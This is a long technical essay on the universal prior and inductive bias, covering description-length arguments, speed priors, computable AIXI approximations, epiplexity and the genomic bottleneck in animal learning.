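At 10 bits per number, the description shrinks from about 5 million bits to 20,000 and then to 30. A program needs only the three numbers in the shortest description and a loop that applies them everywhere. On any ordinary reference machine, the universal prior strongly favours this program over one that lists 2,000 separate numbers.

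But a prior that favours short programs favours repetition more than nearness. A program that links each pressure to the one seven moments earlier is only a few bits longer than a program that links each pressure to the one just before it. If each moment had its own arbitrary partner, listing the partners would take about 10,000 bits.

The same goes for pictures. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every 256 × 256 picture in a collection, always in the same arbitrary way. A program that undoes the scrambling has to store the new position of each pixel, which takes about 954,000 bits. The universal prior therefore favors unscrambled pictures from the start. A learner that ignored pixel positions would find both collections equally hard to learn.

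The universal prior favors smoothness less strongly. A curve of degree 2 needs three numbers and a curve of degree 20 needs 21, so at 10 bits per number the simpler curve's description is 180 bits shorter. But adding a sudden jump at one of 1,000 moments lengthens a program by about 10 bits.

Lin and colleagues warn that their assumptions can fail even when the physics is simple. If we record only some of the variables in a simple system, or complicated functions of them, the data will usually look messy. This is a serious problem for a learner restricted to simple polynomials. The universal prior is less affected, because a program can simulate the whole system and print only what we record. The extra step may add only a few bits to the program's length.

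Representing objects as persistent also shortens descriptions. In a video where a ball moves on a grid of 100 × 100 positions and often rolls behind a screen, a program that doesn't track the hidden ball has to specify where it reappears (13 bits) and at which of 64 moments (6 bits). A program that keeps updating the ball's position doesn't need these 19 bits for each disappearance. If the code for hiding and showing objects takes 200 bits, including it makes the total description shorter after 11 disappearances. Babies may expect hidden objects to persist well before they have seen that many disappearances.

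Symmetric shapes are even easier to specify. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated the evolution of shapes made of 16 square blocks. Each genome was a string of bits specifying the types of block and which edges stick together. Every 16-block shape was equally fit. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but they made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possibilities. Symmetric shapes need fewer instructions, so more genomes produce them.

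Johnston and colleagues found a similar bias towards symmetry in natural protein complexes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, the figures Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of how bodies develop. These results support the universal prior only by analogy, because the rules for assembling blocks or proteins are not universal machines. For such rules, the theory gives only an upper limit on each shape's probability, so a simple shape can still be rare.

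### The length of the laws of physics

Defenders of the universal prior can also argue that it already favours our physics, because the laws are short. Hutter's quick estimate in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) is that a program simulating gravity and the standard model of particle physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long.

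That puts the laws at between 16,000 and 160,000 bits. An uncompressed greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels takes 524,000 bits. If Hutter is roughly right, a learner that starts without the laws of physics loses fewer bits over its whole life than that picture takes.

However, a short description can be hard to find and use. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses Lin and colleagues' argument and says the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work, such as one that recognises dogs from pixels. A ten-page statement of the laws of physics doesn't describe dogs, and working out what a dog looks like from the laws of particles would take an enormous amount of computation.

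### What the laws leave out

The laws alone also aren't enough to predict what a particular person will see next. Hutter lists five things that a complete prediction needs: the initial conditions, the laws of change, the observer's location, the outcomes of random events, and the observer's powers of perception.

He shows why location matters with an extreme example. If we write all the whole numbers in binary and join them together, so that 1, 10, 11 and 100 become 11011100, the resulting infinite string contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe. A very short program can print this infinite string, but we can't use it to predict anything until we know where our universe is in it, and that address is about as long as the recording itself.

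Hutter therefore chooses between theories by adding two lengths:

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

Here q is a program that generates a universe, and s is a program that extracts what the observer sees. For our universe, the part of s that specifies the observer's location is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. The simulation determines when each one formed, so we can number them by age and pick out the Sun with 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from the eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person from 7 billion. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than it takes to specify the laws of physics.

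The same rule applies to a change of viewpoint. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre need extra calculations to work out what we see from Earth. Their model is better if it saves more bits in q than it adds to s.

The lengths of the other ingredients are harder to estimate. Hutter replaces the human observer with a video camera to keep perception simple, but he gives no figure for the length of the program that turns a simulated universe into the camera's pictures. The initial conditions may have a short description. In an example from Lin and colleagues, about ten cosmological numbers set the statistics of the early universe, and random events add the detail.

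Those random events take up most of the description. If the theory gives the observations o a probability of P(o), describing them takes another

$$|\log_2 P(o)|$$

bits. Any predictor that knows only the laws has the same loss, so this does not put the universal prior at a special disadvantage. But a predictor that already knows what streets and kitchens look like avoids much of it. Such local knowledge could be worth far more than 160,000 bits.

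A learner with little data does better with a partial theory, such as the constant-acceleration formula for a single falling ball. Hutter's rule lets a theory leave some observations unexplained, as long as we add the length of a table of those observations to the length of the theory.

### Building the prior from a physical world

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, raises two objections to the universal prior, one of which concerns symmetry. Lightning is no more likely to strike at a longitude of 0° than at 24.35219°, but 0° has a much shorter description. Specifying a longitude to five decimal places takes about 25 bits, so a program that names the place directly can be about 25 bits shorter for 0°.

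This preference would probably not last long. A program that draws each longitude at random gives them all the same probability, and it would have most of the weight once the learner had seen a few strikes at places with no short description.

Janzing also objects that the universal prior ignores disturbance. The prior depends only on a program's length, not on how long the program runs or how easily a small error would ruin its output, while real processes have to survive noise from their surroundings.

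Janzing proposes to replace the Turing machine with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. The rule depends only on each cell and its neighbours, so locality and symmetry are part of the machine. He also wants the automaton to be physically universal. For any finite region and any change to its contents, we must be able to set up the cells outside so that the automaton makes the change by itself, which means that no part of the grid can stay isolated from the rest.

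To get a prior, he divides the grid into two halves. Every cell in the "cold" half starts at 0, and every cell in the "hot" half starts in a random state. The automaton then runs for t steps, and the prior probability of a pattern is the chance of finding it in a given region at that time. The cold half is necessary because these automata are reversible, so a completely random grid would stay completely random.

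The resulting probabilities do not change if we move a pattern along the boundary between the halves, or rotate it in a way that leaves the boundary in place. They do change if we move it towards or away from the boundary. Janzing also defines a physical complexity for each pattern c:

$$C(c)=\min\{\,|R|\log_2|A|+K(t)\,\}$$

R is a region in the hot half that we have to prepare to get the pattern after t steps. It has |R| cells, each with |A| possible states. Suppose a process works only if we first set a million two-state cells to 0. An ordinary program can describe a million zeros in a few dozen bits, but the physical complexity is at least a million bits because we have to clear every cell.

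In 2010 Janzing did not know whether any automaton was physically universal. Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional one in 2014, and Salo and Törmä described a one-dimensional version in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015). Janzing and Wocjan say in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) that Janzing's 2010 preprint will stay unpublished because others have solved its main problem.

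Its questions about the prior are harder to settle. Janzing could not show that every pattern gets some probability, or that a region full of 0s counts as simple. His prior depends on the time t, and he suggests averaging over times, weighting each by 2 to the power −K(t), which makes the prior depend on an ordinary reference machine again. The prior also may not favour lasting objects. Janzing proves that in a physically universal automaton, no preparation of a finite region can keep a pattern in place forever, and Janzing and Wocjan argue that being able to control everything requires this instability.

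An ordinary computer can simulate a cellular automaton with a short program. If the rule and the simulator take 5,000 bits, dominance means that Solomonoff induction loses at most about 5,000 bits, plus K(t), by not starting with Janzing's prior. This loss matters when there is little data, but it is smaller than Hutter's lowest estimate for the laws of physics.

### Worlds with nobody in them

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, think that adding three-dimensional space and simple mechanics to an environment is not enough, because this doesn't add other agents. Mars has the same physics as the Earth but no inhabitants. They say that on many reference machines, environments that contain other agents have a probability of almost zero, so a test of intelligence based on the universal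 prior would be like a test for life on Mars.

They think this leaves out the most important part of human intelligence. They cite research in which chimpanzees and children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks. Choosing human-like environments by hand would correct the omission, but it would give up the aim of a definition that does not depend on humans.

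Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not calculate the probability that they call almost zero. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) provides some experimental support. It describes earlier tests that drew two other agents from a universal distribution. These agents were so simple that it was very hard to find social behaviour in them. People usually scored similarly to simple learning programs, though the lack of social tasks is only one possible reason.

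A prior weight of "almost zero" can still correspond to a modest number of bits. By Hutter's figures, 78 bits are enough to pick out any planet in a simulated universe, including an inhabited one. A predictor that watches other people soon gathers enough evidence to outweigh that low prior weight. But when an agent's score is averaged across environments, the weights are fixed, so social environments with tiny weights hardly affect the result. The objection is therefore stronger against a definition of intelligence than against a method of prediction.

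### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a distribution in which agents have to survive among other agents. They name it after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It works as follows:

1. Draw a base environment μ with probability 2 to the power −K(μ). It must have room for *m* agents and treat them all alike.
2. Draw the *m* agents separately, each with probability 2 to the power −K(π), where π is the agent's program.
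3. Let the agents act. The environment gives each one rewards between −1 and 1, and an agent with average reward R dies at each step with probability d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small numbers.
4. Replace each dead agent with a new one.
5. At each step, with a small probability *c*, replace the environment too, but keep the agents.

After *i* steps, the agents have a new distribution qᵢ, and the probability of a whole social environment is

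$$p_i(\mu,\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m)=2^{-K(\mu)}\prod_{j=1}^{m}q_i(\pi_j)$$

All the agents have the same body, so only their behaviour affects survival. Replacing the environment prevents them from specialising in one world and favours those that do well among any other agents. Sophisticated agents should become more probable as *i* grows, much as mammals are more common on Earth now than they were in the Precambrian.

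How well this works depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so that the chance of dying at each step ranges from 1 to 11 per cent. The best agent then lasts 11 times as long as the worst. If replacements always come from the original distribution, survival can multiply an agent's probability by at most 11. That would offset about 3.5 bits of extra program length, which is little help to an agent whose program is 1,000 bits longer than its rivals'.

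Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow replacements to be drawn from the current distribution, which makes a survival advantage compound. An agent with an average reward of 0.5 has a 3.5 per cent chance of dying at each step. If the population's average chance of dying is 8.5 per cent, this agent's probability grows by 5 per cent per step and overcomes a 1,000-bit disadvantage in about 14,200 steps. But in an actual simulation, the agent would first have to appear by chance, because the process has no mutation or inheritance that could build it gradually from simpler agents.

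Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that the distribution is difficult to apply. It is uncomputable, and it remains intractable even if we replace K with a computable measure. The tester must also choose *m*, *i*, *c*, the death rule and the reference machines. The researchers suggest a more practical procedure, in which agents that pass a test at one level become the other agents in the next level's test.

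In a footnote, they also concede that some reference machine could make the universal distribution match theirs, at least approximately, and add that finding such a machine would be much like writing their definition. This moves the bias into the machine, but it also shows that the bias has a short description. The definition fits on a page, so a computable version of it might take a few thousand bits on a plain machine. A predictor that started without the bias would lose at most that many bits.

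### Agents like oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a reason to expect agents in the same universe to be similar. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions than universes that contain dissimilar ones. If one agent takes 5,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of this size take 10,000 bits, while two copies of the same agent take little more than 5,000.

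This reasoning applies only to an agent that counts itself as part of the universe. AIXI does not, so it needs the full 5,000 bits to describe the first other agent. Even for an embedded agent, the program for a universe with no second agent is slightly shorter than the program for one with a copy of the agent. The prior therefore makes similar neighbours more probable than different ones, without making it more probable that neighbours exist.

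The same is largely true of the physical regularities. A preference for short programs already favours laws that hold everywhere, symmetric shapes and fixed arrangements of pixels. It gives a learner much less reason to expect that jumps are rare, that a ball will come back the first time it disappears, or that the learner lives on an inhabited planet. Someone has to add these expectations, or the learner has to get them from data.

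The universal prior does exclude environments that contain a second AIXI. AIXI is not computable, so neither are these environments, and the prior gives them no weight. No amount of data can change that. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. Each player's beliefs should give some probability to the strategies that the other players actually use, including strategies as sophisticated as the player's own.

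Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that a machine can use to check whether some machine's probability of printing 1 is above a given threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will print 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the oracle's answer. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and there is no contradiction.

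With this device, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of players who are uncertain which of these strategies the others use. They also show that a computer can approximate the construction as closely as we like, although it cannot determine how close the approximation is. The gap they fill matters for ideal agents that interact with equally capable agents. If people and existing machines are computable, the ordinary universal prior already gives them some weight.

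## Counting the cost of computation

So far we have measured a missing bias by the extra data a learner needs. A real learner also has to find good programs, and each missing bit of bias doubles the work of a blind search.

Suppose the best program for some data is 100 bits long on a plain reference machine. A learner that tries programs in order of length needs about 2¹⁰⁰ trials to reach it, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second. If a bias gives the same program a 40-bit code, the search takes about 2⁴⁰ trials, or 18 minutes. The bias makes the search about a billion billion (2⁶⁰) times faster.

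The same bias saves very little data. Without it, the bound on Solomonoff induction's total log loss rises by 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of text. Defenders of the universal prior can therefore be right that the bias is trivial in terms of data, even though critics are right that it is indispensable in terms of computing time.

Reusable parts reduce search in the same way. DreamCoder's library cut its sorting program from 32 function calls to five. If each call were a choice among 32 options, the program would shrink from 160 bits to 25, and a blind search would find it 2¹³⁵ times faster.

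### Putnam's diagonal argument

Faster computers would not remove every limit. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

1. Suppose that p is a computable predictor that eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly.
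2. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, calculate p's probabilities for the next bit, and choose a bit to which p gives a probability of one half or less.
3. This sequence is computable, because p is.
4. But p loses at least one bit on every symbol, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts step 1.

For example, suppose a predictor only counts 1s and 0s. After n bits, it assigns probability (number of 1s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. If we choose 1 whenever the two probabilities are equal, the construction produces 101010, repeating forever. This pattern is very simple, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. We could add a test for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would fail on some other sequence.

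This argument fails for the universal prior only because no computer can calculate the prior's predictions. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weights of those that print x, since the total can only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as both totals grow.

Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approximate the universal prior's predictions from below. If one could, we could feed it 1s until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded one half, then supply a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the universal prior would lose more than one bit on each of infinitely many 0s, which dominance rules out. Anyone who approximates the predictions therefore has to decide when to stop without knowing how close the approximation is. If a program makes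 that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Which biases does this require?

Every learner we can run therefore has a restrictive bias, meaning that it never learns some sequence that another computable learner can predict. Grigoryan infers more specifically from uncomputability that real intelligence must exploit compositional, causal and physical structure.

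Putnam's argument does not support this. The sequence that a learner fails to learn depends on the learner's own predictions, and need not involve objects, causes or grammar. A predictor that considers only patterns that repeat within 1,000 bits is computable and highly restrictive, but has none of the three biases. A learner with all three would still fail to learn some computable sequence.

Limiting a source's running time and program size can be enough to make it learnable. Building the sequence that defeats a predictor requires running the predictor at every step, so a source that is much faster than the predictor may be unable to produce it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that fixes in advance how much time a source may use and how much of its program it may read. A single predictor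 can then learn every source within suitable limits, and it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

Grigoryan therefore also needs the premise that compositional, causal and physical biases save computation in a world like ours. Attempts to make Solomonoff induction and AIXI computable give some idea of how much computation there is to save.

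### Charging programs for their time

A learner cannot really try programs one after another, because it would get stuck on the first one that never finished. Leonid Levin's search method from the 1970s avoids this by running many programs for limited times. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ, up to i bits, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program p that needs t steps therefore finishes in the first phase for which

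$$\ell(p)+\log_2 t \le i$$

A program can be ten bits longer than another and still finish in the same phase if it runs 1,024 times as fast. According to Filan and colleagues, the first k phases take (k − 1)2ᵏ⁺¹ + 2 steps in total. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes by phase 30, after about 62 billion steps of searching. A 30-bit program that also needs 1,024 steps finishes by phase 40, after about 86 trillion.

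In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior, which he called the speed prior. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that divides the weight of each program by its running time t(p,x):

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Up to a constant factor, the numerator in Schmidhuber's original speed prior is 2 to the power −2ℓ(p). This counts the length of a program twice, so a bias that would shorten the program by 60 bits is worth 120 bits.

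A prior can penalize running time without needing much more data to predict well. If a 100-bit program prints the data in about a million steps, the variant's total log loss is at most 100 + 20 = 120 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that the variant predicts well whenever a computer can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. If the source is also deterministic, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove a similar result only when the source is deterministic.

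The remaining problem is the time it takes to compute these priors. Filan and colleagues give the following upper limits for a close approximation:

| Prior | Any data | Data that a program can generate in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's original | Exponential time | Polynomial time |
| Variant that counts length once | Doubly exponential time | Exponential time |

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for all data, and the proof again uses Putnam's construction. If either prior could be, the sequence designed to defeat it could also be generated in polynomial time. The prior would then have to predict that sequence well, which is a contradiction because the sequence was built so that the prior would predict it badly.

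Hutter's AIXItl limits the agent in a similar way. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs them for at most t steps. Grigoryan gives its running time as roughly 2ˡ × t and suggests that students try it on a 3 × 3 grid with l up to 15 and t up to 50. That comes to about 1.6 million steps. Hutter's lowest estimate for the length of the laws of physics was 16,000 bits. With l that large, 2ˡ has 4,817 digits, which is far too many programs for a blind search to find the laws.

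### An approximation that remembers four moves

Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an ordinary computer (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). It replaces both parts of AIXI that take a lot of computation. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them, and it predicts with context trees instead of programs.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Some branches use only the last bit and others use more, up to a maximum depth D. Each branch ends in a count of the 0s and 1s that have followed those bits. The prior weight of a tree is 2 to the power of minus its number of nodes, not counting nodes at depth D. If D is at least 2, a tree that uses no past bits has one node and a weight of 1/2, and a tree that uses only the last bit has three nodes and a weight of 1/8.

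The agent averages over every tree up to depth D. When D is 96, there are more than 2 to the power 2⁹⁵ of them, but it doesn't need to list them. For each context s, it calculates

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,C_s+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}$$

P_s is the average probability of the bits that have followed s, and C_s is their probability based only on the counts for s. The two halves represent stopping at s and checking whether the bit before it was a 0 or a 1. At the maximum depth, P_s is just C_s. A new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent past, one at each depth, so an update takes about a hundred small calculations.

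The average takes little computation because the agent assumes that recent bits are enough to predict the next one. This is a strong bias, but not one of the three that Grigoryan names.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door, gains 10 if it finds the gold, and loses 1 each time it listens, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the supposedly safe door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two matching reports gains about 6.7, so the agent has to learn to listen more than once. Other tests included noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it. The agent did at least as well as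 two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with four ghosts in a 17 × 17 maze. The agent could sense adjacent walls, ghosts and food in a direct line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. Each move produced 26 bits of actions, observations and rewards, so a 96-bit context covered about four moves. The agent could not remember the layout of the maze, or a ghost that had gone round a corner several moves earlier. The universal prior includes programs that track the ghost, but no context tree of this depth can.

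*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation (2010)* describes the same approach and concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". That conclusion seems too strong. Veness and colleagues argue that their agent eventually performs almost as well as possible, but only in environments that depend on a limited stretch of recent history and never trap the agent permanently. They also say the argument is not completely rigorous. During training, they had to force the agent to explore at random because it could not plan far enough ahead to see the benefit.

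Grigoryan reports that MC-AIXI-CTW has not scaled to large problems and that its prior lacks the biases of modern neural networks that model their environments. The Pac-Man agent's short memory shows that a bias that saves computation can leave out something important. This example supports his view that practical agents need biases suited to their world, though AIXI's uncomputability is not enough to identify those biases.

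### What a learner with limited time can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much structure a learner can extract from data with limited computation. Let T be the time limit and X the data, treated as random. Among the programs that can calculate the probabilities of data within the limit, take the one that minimises its own length plus its expected log loss:

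$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\text{ within time }T}\{\ell(P)+\mathbb E[-\log_2 P(X)]\}$$

Epiplexity is the length of this best program, ℓ(P*). The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. The output of a good random-number generator looks like coin flips to a learner with limited time, even though a short program produced it.

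Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the log loss during training exceeds its final value. The total is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

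They tried this on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits are enough to specify any rule. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, they soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the later rows were random. With rule 54, they kept improving, and the measured epiplexity was high.

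An observer with unlimited time could predict all three exactly, using only the eight bits of the rule and a short program to apply it. An ordinary computer can do this too, because 48 steps of 64 cells take only 3,072 updates. The networks had difficulty because they had to produce the final row directly, with at most nine layers.

In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, its loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value. But the computation required to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were checking all 2ʰ possibilities. Each additional hidden cell added one bit to the final loss but multiplied the computation, much as each additional bit does in the search for a 100-bit program.

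For large collections of natural data, they derive a formula from the way a network's loss falls as it trains on more examples. For a dataset of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and very large networks, it is

$$\text{epiplexity}\approx\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,N_0^{\beta}\,N^{1-\beta}$$

The constants β and N₀, which describe how quickly the loss falls, are 0.285 and 1.49 billion for text. With these values, a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, after converting from the natural logarithms in the formula. This is about 3 per cent of the information in the text, and the rest looks random to the networks.

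By comparison, Hutter's highest estimate for the laws of physics was 160,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues suggest that much shorter programs might model natural data by simulating physics, but that these would need vastly more computation than any physical learner could perform. The estimate of 90 billion bits may be several times too high, but that hardly matters when the difference is this large. A more serious reservation is that some of those bits encode accidents of history, such as English vocabulary, which the laws of physics alone do not determine.

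Limited time can also make the order of description matter. Symmetry of information is the theorem that keeps the universal prior from favouring the causal direction. Finzi and colleagues prove that it fails for learners restricted to polynomial time, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product seems to be hard. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on a few steps of rule 30, and the networks learned to predict forwards as well as possible but always did worse backwards.

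This gives a learner a reason to store mechanisms from cause to effect when that direction is easier to compute. But the harder direction can be better to learn from. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others with the position first. The position-first data was harder to predict, but after further training, the networks that had learned from it were better at judging which side was ahead and just as good at chess puzzles.

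### Why objects save time

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule refers only to cells, but the grid soon fills with recognisable objects. Some stay still, some repeat a cycle, and small patterns called gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps.

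An observer with unlimited time can just keep applying the rule, but one with less time does better to learn about the objects. On a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells, simulating a million steps takes a trillion cell updates. But if opposite edges of the grid are joined and it contains only one glider, we can tell without simulating anything that the glider will end up where it started, because it will have moved 250,000 cells both horizontally and vertically, which is 250 full trips around the grid in each direction.

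With more objects, the observer also has to know what happens when they collide, so its program becomes much longer than the rule. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth learning to keep growing with the size of the grid. They have not proved this, but an experiment with rule 54 supports the general idea. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, and extracted more structure as their computation increased. Others, which wrote out every fourth row along the way, did worse with little computation. Beyond a certain amount, they suddenly became the better choice and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule.

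Speed priors mostly don't capture this reason for learning about objects. Suppose that knowledge of gliders and collisions adds 300 bits to a program and makes it a billion times faster. The variant Filan and colleagues proposed penalises the slow simulation by only 30 bits for its extra time, so it still favours the simulation by 270 bits. But if an answer is needed before the simulation can finish, as when an animal must avoid a falling rock, only the longer program is useful.

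The concept of an object can therefore be valuable even when it makes the shortest description of the world longer. The universal prior gains nothing from the shortcut, because its computation has no time limit and it can use the slow simulation. Saving computation is a better argument for Grigoryan's physical biases than uncomputability is, but it depends on the world having shortcuts to find. Rule 30 had none that the networks could use, so expecting objects there would not have helped a learner. Rule 54 did have useful patterns, and the networks learned them from examples without starting with a concept of objects. A learner that started with the right concept could have skipped much of that training.

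## Comparing the prior with what animals and people are born with

Many animals seem to start life with the right concepts and skip much of the training. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. He doubts that even the cleverest learning algorithm could produce it in so little time.

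An animal that shows an ability early in life may have learned it quickly, so early abilities do not prove that brains owe their learning to built-in biases. Controlled rearing gives better evidence. Researchers raise an animal without the experience that would teach it an ability and check whether the ability still appears. If it does, the animal probably inherited it. To show that a built-in bias also speeds up later learning, researchers would have to give the same experience to learners with and without the bias. This is rarely possible with animals, but *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* explains how researchers can use artificial neural networks to find out which learning algorithms are enough to produce an ability.

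*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate learning machinery, such as a network's architecture and training objective, from innate content, such as the concept of an object. Both are inductive biases, so someone who denies that babies are born with concepts may still think they are born with strong biases.

### Abilities that appear without experience

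Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and complexity. Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that grow up without seeing any faces prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds examples of turtles that head for the sea after hatching and humans who recognise face-like shapes in the womb.

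Animals and people still learn much of the detail from experience. A rat pup's brain forms a map of space the first time the pup explores outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on the place. People also have to learn which faces belong to whom.

Nobody can raise a baby in a world without objects, so researchers test babies' expectations as early as they can. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, violation of expectation. An infant sees two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and researchers measure how long the infant looks at each. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards and hide a box. They looked longer when the screen kept going through the space where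 the box should have been than when it stopped at the box, apparently because they expected the hidden box to still be there.

But a five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has already had about 1,500 hours of visual experience. The experiment shows that the expectation comes early, but not that babies are born with it.

Psychologists who think that such expectations are innate, or that evolution has prepared infants to acquire them very early, call them core knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, lists four kinds:

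- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which act efficiently to achieve goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Composition and causation are not on this list. Chollet puts them, along with continuity in space and time, among the assumptions that may govern how people learn. These three assumptions are close to the three kinds of structure that Grigoryan says AIXI discards, but the experiments on objects provide little evidence about whether people are born expecting composition.

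### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and carries 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, less than a gigabyte.

Zador compares this with the wiring of the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to say which neuron a connection leads to. A complete list would therefore need

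$$10^{11}\times 10^{3}\times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to store its wiring. A table of all possible connections between its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

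Only part of the 6.2 billion bits can describe biases, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body. A genome's size is also a poor guide to what it produces, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. On the other hand, a genome does nothing without a cell, so a program that imitated a newborn would also have to describe the fertilised egg and the chemistry inside it.

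If we leave the egg aside, dominance implies that Solomonoff induction loses at most about 6.2 billion bits by starting without anything that a newborn's genome provides. Whether this is a lot depends on how long the learner has:

| Learner | Time available | Bound on extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adult of 30, awake 16 hours a day | 630 million seconds | about 10 bits per second |
| Five-month-old infant | 5.4 million seconds | about 1,150 bits per second |
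| Colt learning to walk | 10,000 seconds | about 620,000 bits per second |

(The last row assumes that a horse's genome is about as large as ours, which is average for a mammal.) For the colt, the bound on the loss per second is larger than the size of an uncompressed greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels, so it guarantees nothing useful. The real loss could be far smaller, but the colt has no time to wait and see. Zador points out that a species born with 98 per cent of its adult abilities will outcompete an otherwise equal one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest.

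### Squeezing a network through a small genome

A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to contain rules for growing them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. He suggests that the bottleneck may be helpful, because general rules are more likely to work in new situations than a long list of details.

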